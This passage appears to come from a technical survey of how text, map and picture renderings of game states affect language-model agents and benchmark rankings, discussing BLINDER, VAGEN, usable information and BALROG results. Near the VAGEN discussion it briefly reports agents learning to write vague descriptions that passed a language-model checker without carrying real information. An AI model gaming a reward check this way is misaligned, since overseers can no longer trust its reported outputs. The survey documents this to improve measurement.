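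ALFWorld compared BUTLER, which reads sentences, with two versions that used numerical features from image networks instead. In familiar rooms, the sentence version completed 18.8 per cent of tasks and the image versions 10.0 and 11.4 per cent. In new rooms, the sentence version completed 10.1 per cent and the image versions 6.0 and 4.5 per cent, a difference of only about five to eight tasks out of 134.

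One image version used features from the same Mask R-CNN that supplied object names for the sentences. The text and image versions therefore both benefited from its earlier training in recognizing objects, which makes the comparison fairer than one between simulator labels and raw pixels. Naming the objects seems to have made the information easier for the policy to use. It also removed differences in colour and shape that could distract the policy in a new room.

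In another experiment, training was much faster in the text household. All the agents received perfect descriptions and perfect movement, even in the visual simulator. The last column is calculated from the published speeds.

| Training environment | Familiar rooms (%) | New rooms (%) | Episodes per second | Hours for 50,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text household | 27.1 | 34.3 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
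| Visual simulator | 33.6 | 23.1 | 0.9 | 15.4 |
| Mixture of both | 21.4 | 23.1 | 0.7 | 19.8 |

The agent trained in the text household solved 46 of the 134 tasks in new rooms, compared with 31 for the agent trained in the visual simulator. Training in the visual simulator gave better results in familiar rooms. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that the text game lets an agent learn the general steps of a task without the failures caused by collisions and other physical details. Both agents read text in this experiment, so the difference can't come from text being easier to read than pictures.

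Training in both environments did not combine their advantages. The agent trained on the mixture practised in the text household three quarters of the time, but it did no better in new rooms than the agent trained only in the visual simulator, and it did worse in familiar rooms. Mixed training was also slower than training in either environment alone, which is surprising because most episodes took place in the faster text household. Switching between the two may have added delays, and the agent may have needed more than 50,000 episodes to learn from both.

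An agent can be evaluated on ALFWorld using text alone. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), for example, treats ALFWorld as a text environment where the agent reads the names of things in the room and replies with one of ten skills. The agent may still have to search drawers and cabinets for an object, but unlike BUTLER, it never has to recognize one in a camera image.

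Current vision-language models don't need a separate program like BUTLER's to convert pictures into sentences. The agents in *Gym-V* received captions and pictures together, so their results don't show whether practice with text alone transfers to pictures. To find out, researchers could train one model on text in some levels and on pictures in others, then test it on pictures of the levels it had seen only as text. Comparing it with a second model that had the same amount of picture training but no text training would show how much the text training contributed.

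## Selecting, renaming and rewriting the description

A description can change what an agent does even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent is playing NetHack and its character stands near a potion, a staircase and some lava. A program could leave the lava out of the description, or replace the word "lava" with an arbitrary code, without telling the agent anything false. Researchers have studied both changes. They have also trained agents to write their own descriptions before acting, and those descriptions can contain mistakes.

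### Choosing which facts to show

Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Perception*, train a program called BLINDER to choose the facts that a language model receives. BLINDER starts with a list of true statements about the current state. In NetHack, the language wrapper supplies 30 to 40 of them, from "You see a lava near south southeast" to "Dexterity: 13". A description is any subset of this list, and BLINDER builds it one statement at a time. At each step, it adds the statement ω that gives the highest value of

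V(x ∪ {ω}, τ),

where x is the description so far, τ is the task, and V estimates how useful the description will be. BLINDER stops when no remaining statement would increase V.

For example, suppose the empty description has a value of 0.20. Adding the potion's location would raise it to 0.60, adding the stairs would raise it to 0.35, and adding the lava would lower it to 0.15. BLINDER adds the potion's location. If the stairs would now raise the value to 0.65 and the lava would lower it to 0.55, BLINDER adds the stairs. It then stops if no other addition would raise the value.

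To define usefulness, Nottingham and colleagues recorded expert play. The reward for a finished description is the probability that the language model, after reading it, chooses the expert's action a*:

R(x, τ) = P(a* | x, τ)

Nobody has to mark individual statements as relevant. Training reduces computation by assembling descriptions at random and calculating their rewards only once. V is a 780-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 trained on these descriptions to predict the reward from the task and the unfinished description. Its predictions are only approximate because they are for descriptions completed at random, whereas BLINDER selects the remaining statements carefully.

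A person recorded the training data, 25 expert games from five MiniHack tasks, in less than an hour. The five test tasks were new and harder. In two of them, the agent had to eat a pear or put on shoes in a large room with monsters and irrelevant items. In the other three, it had to pick up an item and use it to cross lava, whereas in training it had always started the lava tasks with the item in its inventory.

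BLINDER removed 83 per cent of the statements on average, which would leave about six out of 35. Nottingham and colleagues report that this improved success by up to 150 per cent over the full list. BLINDER was trained with the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model, which did at least as well with the shortened descriptions as with the full list in every task. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, did better with the shortened descriptions in three of the five tasks.

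Nottingham and colleagues also made a hand-picked version by choosing keywords for each task and keeping every statement that contained one. BLINDER beat it in the three lava tasks. They suggest that BLINDER had learned to show different facts at different stages, such as the potion's location before the agent picks it up and the stairs afterwards. A fixed list of keywords can't do this, but a person choosing facts on every turn could, so the result doesn't show that BLINDER chooses better than people.

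Selecting statements avoids errors that summarizing them can introduce. When the researchers asked a language model for a summary, it sometimes wrote "You have an apple" although the apple was on the floor. An agent that relied on this sentence might try to eat the apple before picking it up. BLINDER can't make this error because it copies its statements from a list of true ones.

However, a true description can help the model without explaining the right action. In one of the paper's example games, GPT-3.5 drinks a potion that lets it float over lava, then moves east four times. On each of these turns, the description lists only its dexterity, 16 flint stones and 25 rocks, none of which indicates that the stairs are to the east. The model may have picked up the direction from the sample turns in its prompt. BLINDER's reward favours any true statements that make the expert's action more likely,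 even if they don't explain it. Leaving out the lava may even have helped, if mentioning it would have stopped the model from crossing, but the same omission could kill a player who hadn't drunk the potion.

BLINDER also helped a robot arrange objects on a table with ten positions. The full description compares each position with the other nine, which gives 90 sentences. Many are redundant, since "the orange is to the right of the apple" also means the apple is to the left of the orange. BLINDER learned from examples with two or three objects, and its descriptions still helped with up to four objects it had not seen in training.

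Selecting statements also takes computing. To choose six statements from 35, BLINDER must evaluate 35 + 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 = 195 descriptions, plus another 29 to find that adding a seventh doesn't help. The shorter prompt saves money with a large commercial model and leaves room for more examples. With a small model, running BLINDER may take more computing than the shorter prompt avoids.

### New names for the same things

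A language model can avoid lava from the first turn if it reads the word "lava", while a new policy needs practice to learn that the number 9 is Minigrid's code for lava. Researchers can test how much a model relies on such words by changing them.

Carta and colleagues did this in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, after training Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text. The table gives success rates without further training.

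| Tasks | Change | Trained model | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| All | "key", "ball" and "box" become "chair", "table" and "car" | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| All | colours get new names, such as "jade" for green | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| All | invented words, such as "faze dax" for "red key" | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| All | synonyms for actions, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" | 0.12 | 0.15 |
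| Going to an object | only the actions are in French | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Going to an object | everything is in French | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Carta and colleagues write that invented words lowered the success rate by 13 per cent, but their table shows a drop of only one percentage point. The success rate of another version of the model, trained only to go to objects, fell from 0.82 to 0.74 with invented words.

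Object names can matter more than this result suggests. The new words appeared in both the instruction and the observation, so a model told to go to the "faze dax" could look for the same words in the description. The meaning of "key" matters when the agent has to unlock a door, because "dax" gives no hint that the object opens anything. But the model had not learned to unlock doors reliably even with the normal names, so renaming could not lower its performance on that task much.

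Changing the words for actions had a much larger effect. Carta and colleagues point out that the trained model still did better with synonyms than the untrained one, but it did no better than random actions. They suggest that it had overfitted to the original commands. The method for choosing actions may have made this worse, because summing over a command's tokens tends to give longer commands lower scores. Training can correct this for the original commands, but not for new ones. In French, for example, the model might keep choosing "prendre" (pick up) over the longer "aller tout droit" (go forward) and never reach the object. This could explain why it did worse than random, and counting how often it chose each action would test this.

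The names of actions can also help a model learn. In a task where agents had to go to an object, Carta and colleagues gave them either only the three useful actions or nine actions that included "sleep", "do nothing" and "think". After 50,000 steps, the pretrained model was hardly ahead of the next-best agent with three actions, but with nine its success rate was 35 percentage points higher than the next-best agent's. It probably ignored the useless actions because of what their names mean.

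Renaming objects does much more harm when the new names appear only in the instruction and not in the observations. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests four small language models, trained by reinforcement learning, in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. The average score was 50.9 with the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when the actions were reworded, and 29.9 when the objects were replaced with synonyms. With synonyms, the agent had to recognize that two different words referred to the same thing, whereas Carta and colleagues' agent could match identical words.

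Misleading names can be worse than meaningless ones. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) asked language models to predict from the rules of 35 games how the state would change over several steps. It then replaced the names in the rules with generic placeholders, random strings or unrelated dictionary words. Accuracy fell only slightly overall. It was lowest with dictionary words, probably because their ordinary meanings conflicted with the rules. Of the three replacements, random strings worked best, and the paper suggests that they are easier to tell apart than placeholders, which may look alike. The models didn't play the games, so the test doesn't show whether renaming would have led them to choose worse moves.

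The names of objects can also help a model guess rules it has not yet seen applied. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program that simulates a game, based on ten recorded games, and a separate planner uses the program to choose moves. In Minigrid, the model receives labels for objects and actions but no explanation of what the actions do. If none of the recordings shows an agent stepping into lava, the label "lava" can still suggest what would happen.

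Six and colleagues report that performance gradually fell as they withheld information about what things in the environment mean. However, giving generic names to the classes in the code that the model works with made no detectable difference. Those names probably reveal less about the rules than the labels of objects and actions do.

### Descriptions the agent writes itself

An agent that sees only a picture can turn it into text before acting. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter VLM, to do this. In the full version, the model describes the current state, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and then gives its action. The game still provides the same picture, so any improvement must come from what the model writes and how it learns to use it.

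They compared three ways of writing the states. For a small Sokoban board, their example in words places the box to the right of the player and the target below the player. The symbolic form uses `P` for the player, `X` for the box, `O` for the target, `#` for a wall and `_` for floor:

```
P_O
_X_
#
```

The structured form is a record of coordinates:

```
{'player': [0,0], 'box': [1,1], 'target': [2,0], 'wall': [0,2]}
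```

Such descriptions can easily disagree, as they do in the example. The sentence places the target below the player, but the map places it two cells to the right in the same row. The coordinates `[2,0]` match the map if the column is listed first, but they match the sentence if the row is listed first.

The table below gives success rates after training. In FrozenLake, the player must cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole. In PrimitiveSkill, a robot arm moves objects with commands that include exact coordinates.

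| What the model writes before its action | Sokoban | FrozenLake | PrimitiveSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| reasoning in any form | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| current state and reasoning | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| reasoning and next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| current state, reasoning and next state, with states in words | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| the same, with states as records | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
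| the same, with states as maps | 0.49 | 0.49 | not tested |

Words worked best of the three forms in Sokoban and FrozenLake. In Sokoban, the model that wrote records succeeded half as often as the model that wrote nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the record-writing model couldn't reliably read exact positions from the picture, so its records contained errors. A wrong coordinate can lead to a wrong push, whereas a vague phrase such as "to the right" may still be correct. They also suggest that the model had too little experience with symbolic maps to interpret them well.

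Records scored slightly higher than words in PrimitiveSkill (0.94 to 0.91), but the prompt there already listed the objects' positions, so the model could copy the coordinates instead of estimating them from the picture. *VAGEN*'s abstract calls structured formats "essential for high-precision manipulation", which is too strong for a difference this small. The published scores for the four PrimitiveSkill tasks are all close to multiples of one eighth, which suggests eight test games per task. If so, the difference is one game out of 32.

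The score of zero for describing only the current state in PrimitiveSkill is also hard to interpret. The same model reached 0.66 when it could reason in any form, so the description is unlikely to have made the task impossible. Training may have failed in that condition. The results include one score for each condition and no measure of variation between training runs, so it isn't clear how often training would fail this way.

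Wang and colleagues then added a reward for accurate descriptions. Another language model compared the agent's text with facts from the simulator, such as the positions of the player and boxes. They also changed the training method to assign credit to each turn separately. Together, the changes raised the success rate from 0.61 to 0.79 in Sokoban and from 0.91 to 0.97 in PrimitiveSkill, but only from 0.71 to 0.74 in FrozenLake. The agent still played from pictures, but during training it benefited from facts that weren't explicit in them.

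### Changes in behaviour

To see how a description changed an agent's play, researchers have to record the agent's actions as well as its score. An agent may fail because it never finds the target, doesn't recognize it, or repeats a useless move, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* uses a "taken rate" to separate trouble recognizing an object from trouble finding it. The rate is the share of steps with the target in view on which the agent takes it, counted up to the first time it does so. An agent that sees a cup on four steps and takes it on the fourth has a rate of 25 per cent. Steps before the cup comes into view don't count, so a long search for it doesn't lower the rate.

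Carta and colleagues measured success, as well as action probabilities on 11 fixed prompts throughout training. Even before training, the model gave high probabilities to movement commands when the goal was to go somewhere, and to "pick up" when the goal was to pick something up. In one prompt, the goal was to put a ball next to a box two steps ahead. The right action was to drop the ball in the empty cell between them, but at the end of training the model was still almost as likely to move forward as to drop it. The prompts used the original English words, so they don't show how renaming changed the model's action probabilities.

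Nottingham and colleagues trained BLINDER with the probability of the expert's action as the reward, but their main test results are success rates. They print some complete games, including the one with four moves east, but don't count repeated or invalid moves across all games. The report of invalid diagonal moves in Crafter describes a change in behaviour but gives no scores.

Wang and colleagues measured success and the entropy of the model's responses, a measure of how varied those responses are likely to be. Entropy fell steadily during training, with or without the reward for accurate descriptions. Early responses were varied and detailed, while later ones were short and followed a template. Wang and colleagues describe this as reduced exploration, but a model can try different moves while using the same wording. They did not report entropy separately for words, records and maps, so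 the results don't show whether the form of the description affected exploration.

Rewarding descriptions also taught some agents to write general statements that passed the language model's check but contained little information about the actual board. An agent can therefore earn more reward for its descriptions without getting better at reading the picture, so success in the game must still be measured separately.

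## Whether any renderer is neutral

People who compare agents often want a renderer that favours none of them. They may call a renderer neutral for any of four reasons:

- it keeps all the information in the state;
- every agent finds it equally easy to read;
- it is the environment's native form, or the form that people see;
- it leaves the ranking of the agents unchanged.

A renderer can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, an encrypted copy of the state keeps all the information, but an agent without the key can't use it to play.

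### Renderings that keep all the information

For an agent with unlimited computing power, all lossless renderings are equally good. Suppose that a decoder D recovers every state from the renderer Ω, so that D(Ω(x)) = x, and let π be the best policy for an agent that receives the state itself. An agent that receives only the rendering o can decode it and then follow π:

ρ(o) = π(D(o))

In state x the rendering is Ω(x), so ρ(Ω(x)) = π(D(Ω(x))) = π(x). Both agents therefore act the same way in every state and earn the same average reward. The agent that sees the rendering also can't do better than the one that sees the state, because the agent that sees the state could compute Ω(x) and use any policy that takes the rendering as input.

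The same argument applies to two renderings of a partial view if a program can convert each into the other. For example, Minigrid encodes each cell as three integers, and a wrapper converts these into twenty zeros and ones. An agent with memory can decode each observation as it arrives.

The proof assumes that decoding takes no computation and that the agent knows both the code and the rules of the game. The second assumption matters because words such as "lava" give clues about the rules. An agent that doesn't yet know the rules can learn more from that word than from Minigrid's code 9, however much computing power it has.

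### Blackwell's ordering of lossy renderers

Most renderers lose something, and a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953 makes it possible to compare some of them. It treats an observation as a signal about an unknown state. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, describe each source of signals by the probability κ(o | x) that it produces observation o in state x. Source 1 is a garbling of source 2 if someone who sees only the output of source 2 could produce the output of source 1, adding random noise if necessary:

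κ₁(o₁ | x) = Σ λ(o₁ | o₂) κ₂(o₂ | x), summed over all o₂

The conversion λ depends only on o₂, not on the state. By Blackwell's theorem, source 1 is a garbling of source 2 if and only if the best decisions based on source 2 are at least as good as those based on source 1 in every decision problem, whatever the rewards and state probabilities.

Half of the proof is short. If source 1 is a garbling of source 2, an agent with source 2 can garble the signal itself and then use whatever rule works for source 1, so it never has to do worse. The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if source 1 is not a garbling of source 2, source 1 is better in some decision problem.

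For renderers without randomness, renderer 1 is a garbling of renderer 2 exactly when any two states that look the same in renderer 2 also look the same in renderer 1. The table applies this test to renderings from earlier sections.

| Renderings | Order |
|---|---|
| Full Minigrid array; the version with only positions and object types | the full array is at least as good for every task |
| Minigrid's integers; the same data as zeros and ones | equivalent |
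| NetHack prose; NetHack character map | neither is a garbling of the other |
| NetHack prose with the map; either one alone | the combination is at least as good for every task |

In NetHack, a player deciding whether to attack an adjacent `d` needs the prose description to tell a jackal from a pet dog, but a player working out how many darts there is time to throw needs the map's exact distances. Blackwell's ordering is partial because of cases like these, where each format is better for a different decision, so it doesn't rank either format above the other.

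Counting the bits of information in an observation doesn't show how useful it is for making decisions either. Rauh and colleagues give an example with three states and two possible signals, in which the best decisions earn 1/2 on average with signal X₁ and 3/8 with signal X₂. Calculating from their table of probabilities, we find that X₂ removes about 0.66 bits of uncertainty about the state and X₁ only 0.31. But much of what X₂ reveals concerns a state in which every action earns nothing. Similarly, a renderer that describes the floor in detail but omits the lock on the door can give an agent more information without helping it choose an action.

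Agentick's five renderings differ in the information they contain, which Berseth lists as one of the benchmark's limitations. He concludes that Agentick tests decisions "given a particular observation format, not observation-agnostic intelligence".

Adding to an observation is a common way to improve it, but it can make an agent perform worse. BALROG adds pictures to unchanged text in BabyAI, Crafter and Baba Is AI, and GPT-4o won far fewer games with them in BabyAI and Baba Is AI. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the basic rule that seeing X and Y together is more informative than seeing X alone. The rule implies that extra information never hurts what *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) calls a Bayesian decision maker, but such an agent works out the correct probability of each state from every signal and then chooses the best action, which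 no language model does reliably.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure how much information a limited predictor can get from an observation. They start with a set V of allowed predictors, such as all the parameter settings of one neural network. Each predictor f receives an observation o, or a blank input ∅, and assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct answer, so the penalty is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and two bits for 1/4.

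H_V(Y | O) = lowest average penalty that predictors in V can approach when they see O

H_V(Y | ∅) = the same without seeing O

I_V(O → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | O)

The last quantity is the usable information in O about Y. Xu and colleagues require V to allow every predictor to ignore its input, so usable information can't be negative. If V contains all possible functions, it equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, which doesn't account for computing limits.

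A small example shows how re-encoding can help. An agent faces north or south, a door lies to its north or south, and the four combinations are equally likely. A compass code gives the agent's direction and the door's, with 0 for north and 1 for south. A relative code gives the agent's direction in the same way, followed by 1 if the door is ahead and 0 if it is behind.

| Agent faces | Door lies | Compass code | Relative code | Is the door ahead? |
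|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | north | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | yes |
| north | south | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| south | north | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| south | south | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |

Each code has a different pair of numbers for each of the four situations, so both are lossless. Now let V contain only predictors that compute a weighted sum of the two numbers a and b and turn it into a probability:

s = w₁a + w₂b + c

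P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

In the compass code, the correct answer is yes for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and no for the other two pairs. For any weights, the sums for the two "yes" rows have the same total as the sums for the two "no" rows, so the predictor can't make both "yes" sums high and both "no" sums low. It does best by predicting 1/2 every time. Its loss is then one bit, the same as without any observation, so the usable information is 0 bits.

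In the relative code, the second number is the answer. A large enough weight on that number brings the predictor's penalty arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit for both codes.

Whether two lossless renderings are equally easy to read depends on the reader and the question. If the question is instead whether the door lies to the north, the compass code gives the answer directly, while the relative code leaves this predictor with 0 bits. A predictor that memorizes an answer for each of the four pairs gets 1 bit from either code on either question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about learning systems in general, where usable information depends on a model's built-in tendencies and on how complex a function it can represent.

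Xu and colleagues use encryption as their main example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any fact the message reveals, but the plain text is far more usable to people and language programs. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because transforming an input adds nothing new and only makes it easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information but does not apply to usable information.

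Adding predictors to the set can lower the penalties but never raise them, and if the set is unrestricted, the differences between lossless renderings disappear. This gives some reason to expect stronger agents to depend less on the rendering. In *VISTA*, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same from integer grids as from pictures. But a larger network still cannot represent every possible function, so a new model may not narrow the gap.

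### Measuring what agents can use

An experimenter can use recorded games to estimate the usable information in a renderer's output. The answer Y could be an expert's next action. The experimenter trains one copy of a model to predict the action from the text and another to predict it without the text, then compares their penalties on new states. Repeating this with a map of the same states lets the experimenter compare the two renderings on a common scale. BLINDER's reward, the probability of the expert's action, is a similar measure.

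The measure is limited for agents that play from prompts alone, because it describes the best predictor that training can find, and a prompted model's weights are fixed. A useless picture that a trained model could learn to ignore may mislead a prompted one. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that even with trained predictors, the measure can be negative for a single example, meaning the model would have done better without the input.

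Frey and Ethayarajh also prove that if a decision-maker can use only the predictors in V and receives a logarithmic score for its probabilities, the version of an input with the most usable information gives it the highest expected score. This guarantee is much narrower than Blackwell's. It does not cover a game that rewards moves, where a small error in probability may change nothing or may lose the game.

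They applied the measure to more than six million Etsy product listings. GPT-5-mini first decided how to treat each listing, as a shopping agent might. They then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to predict these decisions, with and without the listing's text. Listings written after the release of ChatGPT had 0.143 bits more usable information, which is more than 40 per cent of the largest possible increase. A study with people found little or no change in the information that humans could use.

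The same change in wording affected two kinds of reader differently. The comparison is observational, and it measures how well the text predicts a model's choice, not how well a model reads facts in the text. It still counts against the idea that everyone can read ordinary prose equally well because everyone uses it.

A benchmark needs a rendering that agents can read well enough for their other abilities to affect the score. Even a rendering that was equally difficult for all agents might not meet this requirement. An encrypted map, for example, is equally unreadable to all current agents and therefore useless for comparing them.

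### Native forms and human views

Using a game in its existing form can still require a choice of format, because simulators often give programs a different format from the one people see.

| Environment | Usual input for programs | Usual display for people |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack | arrays of codes, characters and colours | character map and status lines |
| BabyAI | 7 × 7 × 3 integers and an instruction | picture and an instruction |
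| Crafter | picture | picture |
| ARC-AGI-3, for language models | integer grid | coloured grid |
| TextWorld | text | text |

Only Crafter and TextWorld have the same form in both columns. The program's format also results from earlier design decisions, such as the choice of compact integers for Minigrid.

The human view is better justified because it lets researchers test whether an agent can play under the same conditions as a person. Hafner's rule that Crafter agents may see only the picture serves this purpose. A text wrapper can accidentally change those conditions, as Crafter's probably does at night.

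The same conditions do not make the game equally hard for people and models, though. People have used their eyes all their lives, while a language model may have seen few pictures of small game tiles. Frey and Ethayarajh give the example of a shop that replaces a modern web page with a plain text listing, which an AI agent may find easier to use and a human customer may find worse. Keeping the original page would favour the human customer, so neither version is neutral.

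Paglieri and colleagues added a character map to the NetHack text. The map follows the game's traditional display, but it gives an advantage to models that can read maps.

### Rankings that change with the rendering

A renderer whose output is hard to read could still leave the ranking of agents unchanged, for example if it lowered every agent's score by ten points. The ranking changes if the renderer lowers a better agent's score more than a worse agent's, and the difference is larger than the original gap between them.

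This happened in BALROG with Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The averages below cover the five games both tracks share, with TextWorld removed from the language track.

| Game | Text: Llama / Gemini | Text and picture: Llama / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 72.0 / 58.4 | 66.0 / 58.4 |
| Crafter | 31.7 / 30.2 | 14.5 / 33.5 |
| Baba Is AI | 43.9 / 32.0 | 21.9 / 31.4 |
| MiniHack | 5.0 / 5.0 | 2.5 / 5.0 |
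| NetHack | 0.0 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Average | 30.5 / 25.2 | 21.0 / 25.8 |

Llama leads by 5.3 points with text and trails by 4.8 when the picture is added. The first gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, the second about 2.3 times, and the 10.1-point swing between them about 3.4 times. These ratios are calculated from the published errors for each game and assume independent runs.

The seven models form 21 pairs. Llama and Gemini changed order, and the change in the gap between them was large enough to be unlikely by chance, even for the most extreme of 21 pairs. Four other pairs changed order, but in each, at least one of the two gaps was smaller than two standard errors. The remaining 16 pairs kept their order.

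Crafter and Baba Is AI account for more than four fifths of the swing. In BabyAI, Llama stayed ahead in both tracks. The renderer therefore changed the ranking in some games but not others, and the average depends on which games a benchmark includes. Llama has two published Crafter scores with pictures, and using the lower one would make the reversal larger.

In Crafter and Baba Is AI, Llama played better than Gemini from text alone but worse when a picture was added. The text stayed the same, so missing information can't explain the reversal. The reversal also doesn't mean that either ranking is wrong.

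Drawing the same game differently may be enough to change which model scores higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 3.8 points with Crafter's flat tiles and trailed it by 5.0 with the three-dimensional version, although both gaps are about as large as their standard errors. Text format can also change the ranking. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Llama-3.3-70B solved twice as many mazes as GPT-4o when they were described in prose, but GPT-4o solved far more when they were shown as character maps.

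Changing a prompt's formatting can reverse which of two models scores higher, even when the wording stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering style of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They compared two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. When one model beat the other by at least two percentage points in one format, there was a 14 per cent probability that it lost by at least two points in another. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

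The study's tasks were not games, and its models all date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may be less sensitive to punctuation. But the formats it compared differed much less than prose and a map do, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

### A common renderer or the best one for each agent

The strongest argument for giving every agent the same rendering is that nobody can then win by improving the input. If entrants supply their own renderers, a higher score may come from a better model or from a renderer that did part of the model's work. With a common renderer, the agents receive the same facts in the same words, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

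Testing with a single observation format is also cheaper. Berseth reports that testing on Agentick with one format cost approximately 180 dollars for GPT-5 mini, 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. If each of Agentick's three text formats cost as much as the map, testing GPT-5 mini on all of them would cost about 540 dollars.

Deployed agents often face fixed interfaces too. A company that wants an agent to operate an existing terminal program needs to know which model does best with that program's screen, even if another model could do better with a different screen. Sclar and colleagues accept this argument for people who build a system around a model, and consider it valid for them to choose a single format that works well enough.

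Paglieri and colleagues take this approach in BALROG. They keep the test simple and use one general prompt that they did not tune to any model. Entrants can submit their own prompting methods as a separate type of entry, called an agentic strategy.

However, giving all agents the same renderer does not make the task equally hard for them. Somebody also has to choose the renderer, often after trying it on a particular model, as Park and colleagues did with GPT-4o when they chose Orak's prompts. Interfaces soon change once agents become common, as the Etsy listings suggest, and the people who deploy an agent can convert a page to another format before the model receives it.

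Letting each agent use its best rendering makes more sense when the question is about planning or memory. If a model can find a route through a maze from coordinates but misreads a character map, its score on the map is a poor measure of its planning. Researchers already let different types of agent use different renderings, although Berseth warns that Agentick's comparisons between these types do not match the agents' observations, computing or training help.

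This policy inflates scores. If a model's true score is 50 in each of ten formats and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the best of the ten results will average about 58 by chance alone. Teams that try more formats will tend to get a higher maximum. Choosing the format on one set of levels and reporting the score on another avoids the problem. Agentick would allow this, since it has 2,000 training levels for each task and difficulty, separate from the 25 test levels.

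A harder problem is deciding how much of the agent's reasoning a renderer may do. A renderer might add the line "shortest route: up, up, left" to a complete map. The rendering is still lossless, and the line adds no information in Shannon's sense because the route follows from the map, but the renderer has done the agent's planning. Baba Is AI's wrapper does a little of the agent's reasoning when it works out which word blocks form an active rule.

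A benchmark would therefore have to limit the computation a renderer can do, as well as require all renderings to contain the same facts. For example, it could let renderers change the notation, order or names, but not search for routes. Some cases will be borderline, such as converting coordinates into "3 steps east". The simplest safeguard is to publish the renderer's code and report each agent's score with the common format.

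### Checks on what the text contains

Before attributing bad play to a model, researchers can check whether the observation contains what a player needs. One way is to generate several thousand states, render each one as text, and write a program to reconstruct the original state from that text. Every mismatch is either an error in the program or a fact that the renderer left out.

Searching for identical renderings doesn't require such a program. The experimenter stores each text with its state and looks for texts that belong to more than one state. The experimenter can leave the step counter and other facts that don't affect good play out of the comparison. Random states may miss rare cases, so it helps to change one thing in a state at a time. Moving a distant jackal by one cell would reveal NetHack's coarse distances. Adding a second zombie behind the nearest one would leave Crafter's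 original text unchanged.

Park and colleagues used judgement to group the Orak games by what the screen shows. A systematic test is safer, because the placement of Stardew Valley is doubtful.

Some missing facts are harmless, and a scripted player can help identify them. This is a program that receives only the rendering, extracts the positions from it and chooses moves by fixed rules. If it wins 95 per cent of levels from the full state and 94 per cent from the text, the text contains nearly everything its strategy needs. A win rate of only 60 per cent from the text is harder to interpret, because a better program might win more levels from the same text.

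Agentick's reference players don't provide this check, because they use a programming interface instead of reading the prose. Their success shows only that a program with full access to the state can solve the levels.

Human players can replace the script, as they did in *SmartPlay*'s version of Crafter. So can a trained network, such as the GPT-2 model that Piterbarg and colleagues trained on NetHack text. Success by either shows that at least that level of performance is possible with the rendering, but failure proves little about what the rendering allows.

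### Checks on what the model reads

If the text is sufficient, the harness can then ask the model about it, either before each move or on a sample of turns. Questions might include which cell contains the key, whether the door is locked, or what lies directly south of the player. A program then compares the answers with the simulator's state. Wrong answers point to a reading problem, while correct answers followed by a bad move suggest a planning problem.

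The questions should go to a separate copy of the conversation, because otherwise the model's answers become part of its prompt and may improve its play, as written reasoning did in Agentick. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared a model's descriptions with the simulator during training, but those descriptions were meant to affect the next move. *VisGym*'s test with pairs of matchstick pictures measured perception without any play.

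Paglieri and colleagues also questioned their models in a separate conversation, but about the rules of NetHack. Their five questions included whether rotten food is dangerous and what happens to a player who climbs the stairs on the first level. GPT-4o answered all five correctly, yet when it played, it ate rotten food and left the dungeon by those stairs, which ends the game. Similarly, a model might answer questions about the current state correctly and still not use what it has read when it chooses its moves.

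The last check is to run the same agent with several renderings and report how much its score varies. Sclar and colleagues define the spread of a score m over formats p₁ to pₙ as

spread = max m(pᵢ) − min m(pᵢ)

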